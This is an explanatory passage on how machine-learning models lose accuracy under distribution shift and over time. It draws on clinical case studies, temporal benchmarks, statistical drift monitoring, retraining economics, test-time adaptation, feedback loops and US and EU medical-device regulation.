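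The cause was covariate shift, since dim, blurred photographs were much more common in the clinics than in the earlier test. The model appropriately rejected these images instead of giving confident wrong answers, but patients then had to take another day off work. An accuracy figure that leaves out rejected images does not include that burden. To estimate it, a developer has to measure the rejection rate in the clinics.

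Diagnostic accuracy remained high in a larger prospective study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues ran in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected sight-threatening retinopathy with 94.7% accuracy. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% received a referral, for reasons including disease, poor vision and ungradable images. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard, so the study does not show what would have happened if clinics had relied on the model alone.

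### Whether the losses persist

The 2026 sepsis studies suggest that redesign and local training can recover much of the lost accuracy but do not make performance uniform. However, large losses are not inevitable. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), a review of sepsis research, cites Sepsis Watch, a model that performed strongly across several health systems, though it calls such results uncommon. In imaging, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a pathology model that lost accuracy at one new hospital but not at another.

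Language models can also fail when patients replace prepared test cases. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory. Volunteers who asked the chatbots for help with a medical problem got worse results than with a Google search, because of how they worded their requests. Like the dim photographs in Thailand, these requests were inputs that laboratory testing had not covered.

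### Local, transferred and multi-site models compared

A hospital knows which patients it treats and which scanners and laboratory machines it uses. It can label some of its own cases, train or fine-tune a specialised model on them, and set the model's decision threshold to suit its staff. The hospital then doesn't have to guess how the new setting will differ, whereas most methods for handling shift are unreliable because they depend on such guesses.

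Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared the main options. They trained small neural networks to detect COVID-19 from vital signs and blood tests at four groups of English hospitals. At each one they tested a model trained there, models from the other three used as they were, and the same imported models after fine-tuning on half of the local training data. They also tried keeping an imported model and changing only its threshold, using local data, to aim for a sensitivity of 0.85. This leaves the AUC unchanged:

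| Hospital group | AUC, local model | AUC, imported and fine-tuned | AUC, imported as is | Sensitivity, imported as is | Sensitivity, imported with new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.878 | 0.873 | 0.866 | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| Portsmouth | 0.902 | 0.889 | 0.869 | 0.672 | 0.792 |
| Birmingham | 0.893 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.883 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.902 | 0.925 | 0.915 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

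At the three larger hospital groups, the local model ranked patients best. The AUC of a model imported unchanged was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower, and fine-tuning closed between about a third and three-fifths of that gap. The imported model's sensitivity was well below the target, but setting a new threshold made up much of the shortfall without any retraining. The Bedfordshire figures are weak evidence because the test set there contained only 29 patients with COVID-19.

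A fifth model, trained on data from all four groups, had a lower average AUC than the imported models everywhere except Birmingham, where the two were similar. This is surprising because the speech recogniser that Likhomanenko and colleagues trained on five datasets beat each specialised one. The way Yang and colleagues prepared the data may partly explain the result. They rescaled each test set by its own averages, as a hospital without access to the original data would, but rescaled the multi-site training data only after pooling them. The training data therefore kept differences between hospitals that the test data no longer had. The experiment also doesn't show how the multi-site model would perform at a fifth hospital group.

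Another advantage of an imported model is that a hospital can use it before collecting any local data. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with one and adjusting it as local data accumulate.

### The costs of specialised models

The main difficulty is getting enough cases. To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 370 sick patients. If 3% of admissions involve sepsis, it must follow more than 12,000 admissions. Training a model takes far more cases. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham trial together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, so neither could have built its own model. Pooling records with other hospitals would help, but *A Roadmap for Boosting Model Generalizability for Predicting Hospital Encounters for Asthma* notes that health systems are seldom willing to share raw data. The asthma models it describes,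 each built for one site, lost up to 4.1% of their AUC at others.

A specialised model can also learn shortcuts within its own hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% of images, compared with 33% in the emergency department), so the type of scanner predicted pneumonia. If the hospital had moved scanners between departments, a model that used this cue would have made new errors.

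The hospital therefore has to validate the model again after each change of scanner, laboratory method or admission policy. Performance can differ even between samples from the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays collected at one institution over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set it was developed on and 0.67 on the other.

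### What case studies cannot show

Published cases are not a random sample of hospitals. Suppose 100 hospitals test a model whose average AUC matches the developer's reported figure, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between hospitals. About five will find a drop of more than 0.05. If only those five publish, the published results will show an average drop of about 0.06, even though the average across all 100 hospitals is zero. Selection can also hide failures, because companies prefer to publicise good results and many hospitals adopt a model without testing it. The three cases above are well known partly because something went wrong, so they can show how models fail but can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

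Several things also change at once when a model moves to a new hospital. Epic's development data and the Michigan study differed in their patients, years and definition of sepsis, and nobody can say how much of the lost AUC each difference explains. Zech and colleagues could isolate the effect of pneumonia rates only because they constructed samples that were meant to differ in nothing else.

Hospitals can separate some of these causes by introducing a model in stages. A hospital can first run the model without showing doctors its alerts, as Mass General Brigham did, to measure accuracy before the alerts influence treatment. It can then switch the alerts on in a few randomly chosen wards each month. Comparing wards with and without alerts in the same month removes the effects of season, new equipment and hospital-wide changes in staffing. The comparison should use an outcome that an alert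 cannot create by itself, such as survival, rather than a diagnosis that depends on which tests doctors order.

Such a trial can also show whether the model improves care, which matters most to patients. None of the studies of Epic's model described here measured its effect on deaths. A model's benefit also depends on whether its alerts reach doctors in time and give them new information, so a model with a modest AUC could still help and an accurate one could be useless.

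## Long-term observation: models that decline as conditions change

When a hospital validates a model on its own patients, it measures the model's accuracy only for that period. A few years later, the patients, the equipment and the doctors' habits may all have changed, so even a model specialised for that hospital can face conditions it was not trained for.

### Splitting data by date

Besides sudden and gradual shifts, there are recurring ones, such as the change of seasons. When a change recurs, old data become useful again. For example, records from last winter may be a better guide to this winter than records from last month.

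A random split of the data into training and test sets hides all three kinds, because both sets contain examples from the same weeks. A deployed model never has training data from the week in which it is used.

Suppose a voice assistant takes requests for songs, and each month new releases take over 5% of the requests and keep that share. The recogniser gets 5% of requests wrong if the song was in its training data and 50% if it was not. A random split gives an error rate of about 5%, because nearly every song in the test portion also occurs in the training portion. But six months after training, 30% of the requests are for unfamiliar songs, and the error rate is

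0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 50% = 18.5%.

A developer who trained on older requests and tested on newer ones would have seen the problem in advance.

One split by date is still not enough to show that a model is declining, because the test period may simply be difficult. For this reason, *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) trains models on data from different periods and tests each of them on every later period. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a study of models that predict suicide attempts from health records, isolates the effect of age by comparing an old model with one trained in the same year as the test data:

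$$A(\Delta) = \text{average over } t \text{ of } \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_t - \mathrm{AUC}_{t-\Delta}}{\mathrm{AUC}_t}$$

Both AUCs are for patients in year $t$, and the subscript is the year of training. If a model trained in 2022 has an AUC of 0.80 on patients from 2022 and a model trained in 2018 has an AUC of 0.76 on the same patients, the relative loss in AUC from four years of model aging is 5%.

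Old models can also look worse on new data because researchers have spent years tuning them to one test set. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022) tested this explanation on programs that mark the names of people, places and organisations in text, a task for which researchers had used the same dataset for about 20 years. It attributes most of the decline on newer text to changes in the text rather than to overuse of the test set.

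### Do most models age?

The most striking figure on ageing comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They used 32 datasets: departure delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel. On each dataset they tested four kinds of model, including linear regression and a neural network, which made 128 pairs. For each pair they ran 20,000 simulations:

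1. Choose a random date $t_0$ and train the model on the year before it.
2. Measure the mean squared error (MSE) on test data from the time of training.
3. Measure it again on data from a randomly chosen number of days $dT$ later.
4. Divide the later error by the earlier one:

$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0 + dT)}{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0)}$$

Performance declined as the model aged in 91% of the model-dataset pairs. Some models got worse slowly. Others were accurate for a year and then failed abruptly, although a different kind of model stayed accurate on the same data. In some cases the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew. Errors could also rise and fall once a year, and a neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher seasonal peaks in error than one trained on a full year.

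The 91% is a poor estimate of how many models in use decline. Airports and stocks supply 26 of the 32 datasets, and stocks tend to rise and fall together, so the pairs are far from independent. Vela and colleagues also give no threshold for how much the error must rise to count as a decline. For stocks, squared error can rise even when the model is as accurate as before in percentage terms. If a share price doubles from $100 to $200 and the model is always off by 1%, its squared error quadruples.

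Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes and concluded that ageing is separate from drift in the data, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. This is true only if "drift" means a change that someone would notice in a plot of the data. The risk of a fixed model depends only on the model and the distribution, so it cannot rise unless the distribution changes. The experiments show that how much a barely visible change harms performance depends on the choice of model.

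### Wild-Time

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, collected five datasets with dates and trained models on the earlier years of each. These are the results of ordinary training on new examples from the training years and on examples from later years:

| Task | Years covered | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from US school yearbook photographs | 1930–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
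| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 2008–2019 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Research field from a paper's title | 2007–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% |

Yao and colleagues checked, as in WILDS, that harder examples did not explain the drop. However, they chose only datasets with a substantial drop, so the table does not show how common such drops are. The AUC for deaths in hospital is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.09 between training runs.

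The decline was not always steady. Models trained on yearbooks from before 1970 did better on photographs from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

None of the 12 other methods was consistently better than ordinary training, which agrees with the DomainBed and WILDS results. Training on the years in order, so that the most recent data had the most influence, raised accuracy on paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. CORAL raised the AUC for predicting deaths to 0.78 but lowered accuracy in predicting readmissions to 57.3%.

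### The pandemic and outdated knowledge

The hospital data in Wild-Time end before COVID-19, which changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the University of Michigan had switched off Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020 because this change was causing too many false alerts.

In *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, researchers fine-tuned small language models on radiology reports from 2017 to find neck fractures, then tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022 in overlapping 90-day windows. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, had an average F1 of 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between windows. A model with four billion parameters was more accurate and steadier, with an average F1 of 0.87 and a standard deviation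 of 0.06. The variation between windows cannot be attributed to the pandemic, because the patients' ages, the share with fractures, the length and vocabulary of the reports and the software versions also changed.

Much of a language model's decline over time is concept shift, in which the right answer to the same question changes, as it does for "Who is the prime minister?" *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) tested models on predicting events after their training and found that accuracy fell over successive periods, especially for small versions of larger models. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, presented in 2025, Dai, Teehan and Ren generated questions from daily news and found the same pattern in newer models. Giving a model relevant articles could improve its answers, but the decline remained. A model that searches the web can find the current prime minister, but only if it detects that its own answer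 may be out of date.

### When another component changes

A model's inputs can also change because of other parts of the same system. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), a guide to managing machine learning projects, lists ageing hardware as a cause of decline, since sensors become noisier or fail.

A model's performance can also decline when the system that supplies its input improves. Suppose a program reads a speech recogniser's transcripts and decides what the caller wants. The old recogniser wrote "volume twenty" and often transcribed "pause" as "paws", and the program learned to interpret both. The new recogniser writes "Volume: 20" and sometimes transcribes "pause" as "pores". Its word error rate (WER) is lower, but the program makes more mistakes because it was not trained on these forms. Researchers usually ignore punctuation and capital letters when they compute WER, so testing the recogniser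 alone would not reveal the change in format. Before switching, the developer can run the new recogniser on stored recordings, test the two systems together, and retrain the program on the new transcripts.

### Monitoring with a controlled false-alarm rate

A developer who can get some correct labels after deployment can test each week whether the model's error rate has risen. But even if nothing has changed, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on fresh data for 52 weeks, has a 93% chance ($1 - 0.95^{52}$) of raising at least one false alarm.

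Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. They track the running risk, which is the average risk since deployment:

$$\bar{R}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the risk on the distribution from which the $i$-th example came. The procedure is:

1. From labelled data in the old setting, compute an upper bound $U$ on the old risk that is wrong with probability at most $\delta_S$.
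2. Choose a tolerance $\epsilon$, the largest increase in risk that is acceptable.
3. After each new labelled example, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk. The probability that any of these bounds is ever wrong must be at most $\delta_T$.
4. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \epsilon$.

A false alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong, so its probability is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$ no matter how long monitoring continues. The guarantee requires independent examples and a loss with known limits, but the distribution may change in any way.

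A simple valid bound subtracts a margin from the average loss observed so far:

$$L_t = \hat{R}_t - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(t(t+1)/\delta_T)}{2t}}$$

Suppose $U$ is 7.5%, the tolerance is 5 points and $\delta_T$ is 0.025. If the error rate is 25% from the first day, the alarm comes after about 520 labels, compared with about 18,700 if the rate is 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that need fewer labels, but larger increases are always easier to detect. In one of their tests with distorted handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the image, which a person would barely notice, consistently set off the alarm.

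A running average of a model's errors reacts slowly after a long good period. If the model has been wrong 5% of the time for 10,000 labels and its error rate jumps to 25%, it takes another 6,000 labels for the running average to reach 12.5%. One solution is to start a new test at every step and stop when any of them raises an alarm. A false alarm is then certain eventually, but the average time until one occurs is at least $1/\delta$ steps, where $\delta$ is the false-alarm probability of each test. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method for this problem, and its expected detection delay is again shorter for more harmful shifts.

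### Few labels and many predictions

Labels are often too expensive for this kind of monitoring. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label the remaining data, then correct for its mistakes with a few true labels. In its simplest form, their estimate of the risk is

$$\hat{R} = \underbrace{\hat{R}_{\text{synthetic}}}_{\text{unlabelled data}} + \underbrace{\hat{R}_{\text{true}} - \hat{R}_{\text{synthetic}}}_{\text{labelled data}}$$

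Suppose a recogniser gets 12% of 1,500 commands wrong, judging by the second model's labels. On another 100 commands, which people have checked, the error rate is 10% by the second model's labels and 14% by the true labels. The second model's labels give a rate 4 points too low on the checked commands, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 4 = 16%. This estimate is correct on average even if the second model is poor, because its errors affect both samples equally. A good second model makes the estimate less variable, so the alarm can come sooner. The full method also adjusts how much weight the second model's labels get.

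Zhang and colleagues tested an image classifier on increasingly noisy images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The running risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone, and a method that used no true labels never raised it. When they monitored a language model, the risk crossed the limit at step 280, and their method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. These gains are modest, and both methods would have been slower under a strict false-alarm limit, since the experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%.

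When no labels arrive, a developer must rely on label-free accuracy estimators or on alarms that detect changes in the inputs. Input alarms also have a delay. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared open-source detectors on aerial photographs, using windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. Larger windows generally detected more of the shifts, but a drone that takes one photograph a second needs over a minute to fill the largest. Detectors that score each image individually respond immediately, but they distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones only moderately well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77.

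### When to retrain

In an experiment from *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), malware detectors trained in July and early August found only 60–75% of malicious programs in October, while detectors trained in September found over 95%. The decline was uneven, and on one dataset some of the older detectors again found over 80% of malicious programs by late November.

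*Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* recommends weighing the cost of an update against the cost of a stale model's errors. Suppose retraining costs £1,800, including new labels and tests. The system handles 100,000 requests a month, its error rate rises by 0.1 points a month, and each error costs £1. If the company retrains every $T$ months, the average cost per month is

$$\frac{1{,}800}{T} + 50\,T$$

| Retraining every | Cost of retraining per month | Cost of extra errors per month | Total |
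|---|---|---|---|
| month | £1,800 | £50 | £1,850 |
| 3 months | £600 | £150 | £750 |
| 6 months | £300 | £300 | £600 |
| 12 months | £150 | £600 | £750 |
| 24 months | £75 | £1,200 | £1,275 |

If retraining costs $C$ and the monthly cost of errors grows by $g$ each month, the best interval between retrainings is $\sqrt{2C/g}$ months. A company that is unsure of $g$ loses little by choosing a somewhat wrong interval, since retraining at half or twice the best interval raises the total cost by only 25%.

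Retraining on a fixed schedule works well for gradual change but poorly for sudden change. Suppose that once every two years something raises the error rate by 5 points, which costs a company £5,000 a month until it retrains the model. If the company retrains every six months, it waits three months on average and loses £15,000. A monitor that detects the change in half a month limits the loss to £2,500. Labels for the monitor, at £250 a month, add £6,000 over the two years, and extra retraining adds £1,800, for a total of £10,300. If such changes came only once every five years, the labels alone would cost £15,000, and the monitor would not be worth its cost unless the errors could also hurt someone.

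Retraining does not always restore accuracy. Víquez Segura (2023), in *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift*, simulated repeated retraining of models that predict avocado sales and taxi demand, and found that it helped only partly. After a sudden change, there may be too little new data to learn from. A long window of training data includes outdated examples, while a short one can miss a season. Vela and colleagues warn that automatic retraining can also make a model lose patterns it had learned, or give results that depend on the random starting point. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the old one on recent data and keep the old one as a fallback.

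### Gradual self-training

If new inputs are plentiful but labels are not, a model can sometimes label the new data itself. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed a simple method for distributions that move in small steps:

1. Train a classifier on labelled data from the first period.
2. Use it to label the data from the next period.
3. Train a new classifier on those labels.
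4. Repeat for each later period.

Suppose a classifier separates two classes of numbers, one at −1 and the other at +1, with a boundary at 0. Each year both classes move up by 0.8. After one year they are at −0.2 and 1.8. The original boundary still labels them correctly, and a new classifier trained on those labels puts its boundary halfway between them, at 0.8. After two years the classes are at 0.6 and 2.6, and the new boundary still separates them. The original classifier would now put both in the upper class, so training a new classifier directly on its second-year labels would not help.

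The method needs regularisation, which here means a preference for a boundary far from both classes. Without it, a boundary that stays at 0 fits the first year's labels perfectly and the classifier learns nothing.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees and on yearbook photographs, with labels from 1905–1935 and a test on photographs from 1969–1973:

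| Method | Rotated digits | Yearbook photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the last period only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all periods pooled | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Mistakes accumulate, because each classifier learns from the wrong labels of the one before. Kumar and colleagues proved that the loss after $T$ steps is at most about $\beta^{T+1}$ times the initial loss plus a sampling error, where $\beta$ is at least 2. With an initial loss of 1%, this guarantee is already no better than 64% after five steps. They also constructed cases in which the loss really does grow exponentially. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a less pessimistic bound, of the form

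$$\varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the initial error, $\Delta$ the average distance between consecutive distributions and $n$ the number of examples per step. Each step now adds to the error instead of multiplying it. The product $T\Delta$ is the length of the path from the old distribution to the new one. For a path of fixed length, using more steps reduces the last term but increases $T/\sqrt{n}$, so some intermediate number of steps is best.

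Gradual self-training requires each input to change only a little at a time, which is not the case when very different inputs gradually replace the old ones. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the slowly rotating digits with a mixture of upright and fully rotated ones, and increased the rotated share step by step, accuracy was only 33.5%. So the method could suit a microphone that slowly wears out, but probably not a telephone service whose callers switch one by one from desk phones to mobiles.

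### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation goes further and updates the model on every batch of inputs while it is in use. The best-known method, Tent (2021), adjusts a small set of parameters that rescale the network's internal signals, so as to reduce the entropy of its predictions:

$$H(y) = -\sum_k y_k \log y_k$$

where $y_k$ is the probability the model gives to answer $k$. A prediction of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67 and one of 90% to 10% has 0.33, so Tent makes the model more confident. This can help for a while, if most of the model's leading answers are right. But a model can also minimise entropy by giving every image the same label with complete confidence.

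Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a benchmark long enough to show what happens eventually. Each run has 7.5 million images with distortions that change smoothly, like fog turning to rain, at one of three levels of difficulty:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA (penalises moving far from the original model) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
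| RDumb (resets regularly) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent ended up far worse than no adaptation. RDumb adapts in a similar way to EATA but returns to the original model after every 1,000 batches, so errors cannot build up for long. RDumb had the highest accuracy at all three levels. EATA looked stable here, but with a different network, a vision transformer, its accuracy fell to 38.5% on the medium level, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%. Such failures had not shown up in shorter tests. One method reached 43.8% accuracy on an earlier benchmark a tenth as long, but only 1.1% on the medium level of this one.

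Many newer methods use two copies of the model. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

With the usual $\beta$ of 0.999, the original model's share of the teacher falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and to less than 0.01% after 10,000. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that updating the teacher slowly only delays the collapse. On a stream of distorted images repeated 20 times, one method with such a teacher averaged 7.9% accuracy, below the unadapted model's 18.0%. When they never updated the teacher, the student averaged 31.3%. A fixed teacher is somewhat less accurate in the short term, and neither it nor a reset would help if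 the original model were useless in the new conditions.

These methods use no labels, so they cannot detect when they are making the model worse. Tent also raises confidence by design, which would make any accuracy estimate based on confidence unreliable. A developer who uses one of these methods should therefore keep an unadapted copy of the model and compare it with the adapted one on a small stream of labeled data.

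### Feedback from the model's own decisions

A model can also cause the shift itself, by changing the data used to train its successor. Suppose that 40% of patients with certain test results develop sepsis without early treatment, that early treatment prevents half of these cases, and that doctors give it to everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The original model correctly predicts 40%, so doctors treat these patients and only 20% develop sepsis. A model retrained on those records predicts 20%, so doctors stop treating such patients early and the rate returns to 40%. The next retraining raises the prediction to 40% again, and early treatment resumes.

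Monitoring can make this worse. The original model appears to overestimate the risk twofold because the treatment works, and an alarm could prompt the hospital to replace the model.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining in such a loop settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is suitably smooth and curved. The sepsis example violates the first condition, because a change in predicted risk from 31% to 29% ends the treatment.

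Feedback can also remove the evidence of a model's mistakes. A bank that uses a model to reject applicants never learns which of them would have repaid, so retraining cannot correct an unfair rejection. To find out, the bank can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. A hospital can't ethically withhold treatment at random, but it can record which patients triggered alerts and which were treated, and account for this when it retrains the model.

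### What medical regulators require

A 2022 US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device, so that the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness need a new review. A plan can cover automatic updates, but the manufacturer must define their limits beforehand, which would be difficult for a method like Tent.

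The FDA's requirements for monitoring are looser. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a gradual loss of accuracy may cause no single event that anyone recognises as reportable. The agency recommended plans for monitoring how AI devices perform in use in draft guidance issued in January 2025, and it can make monitoring a condition of authorising a particular device.

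The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on every device throughout its life. For medium- and high-risk devices, they must also write safety reports every one or two years, depending on the class. The EU's AI Act will add its own monitoring duty for many medical devices, in 2027 at the earliest. Neither law sets a maximum fall in accuracy or a minimum number of labelled cases, so manufacturers have to choose and justify the threshold for an alarm.
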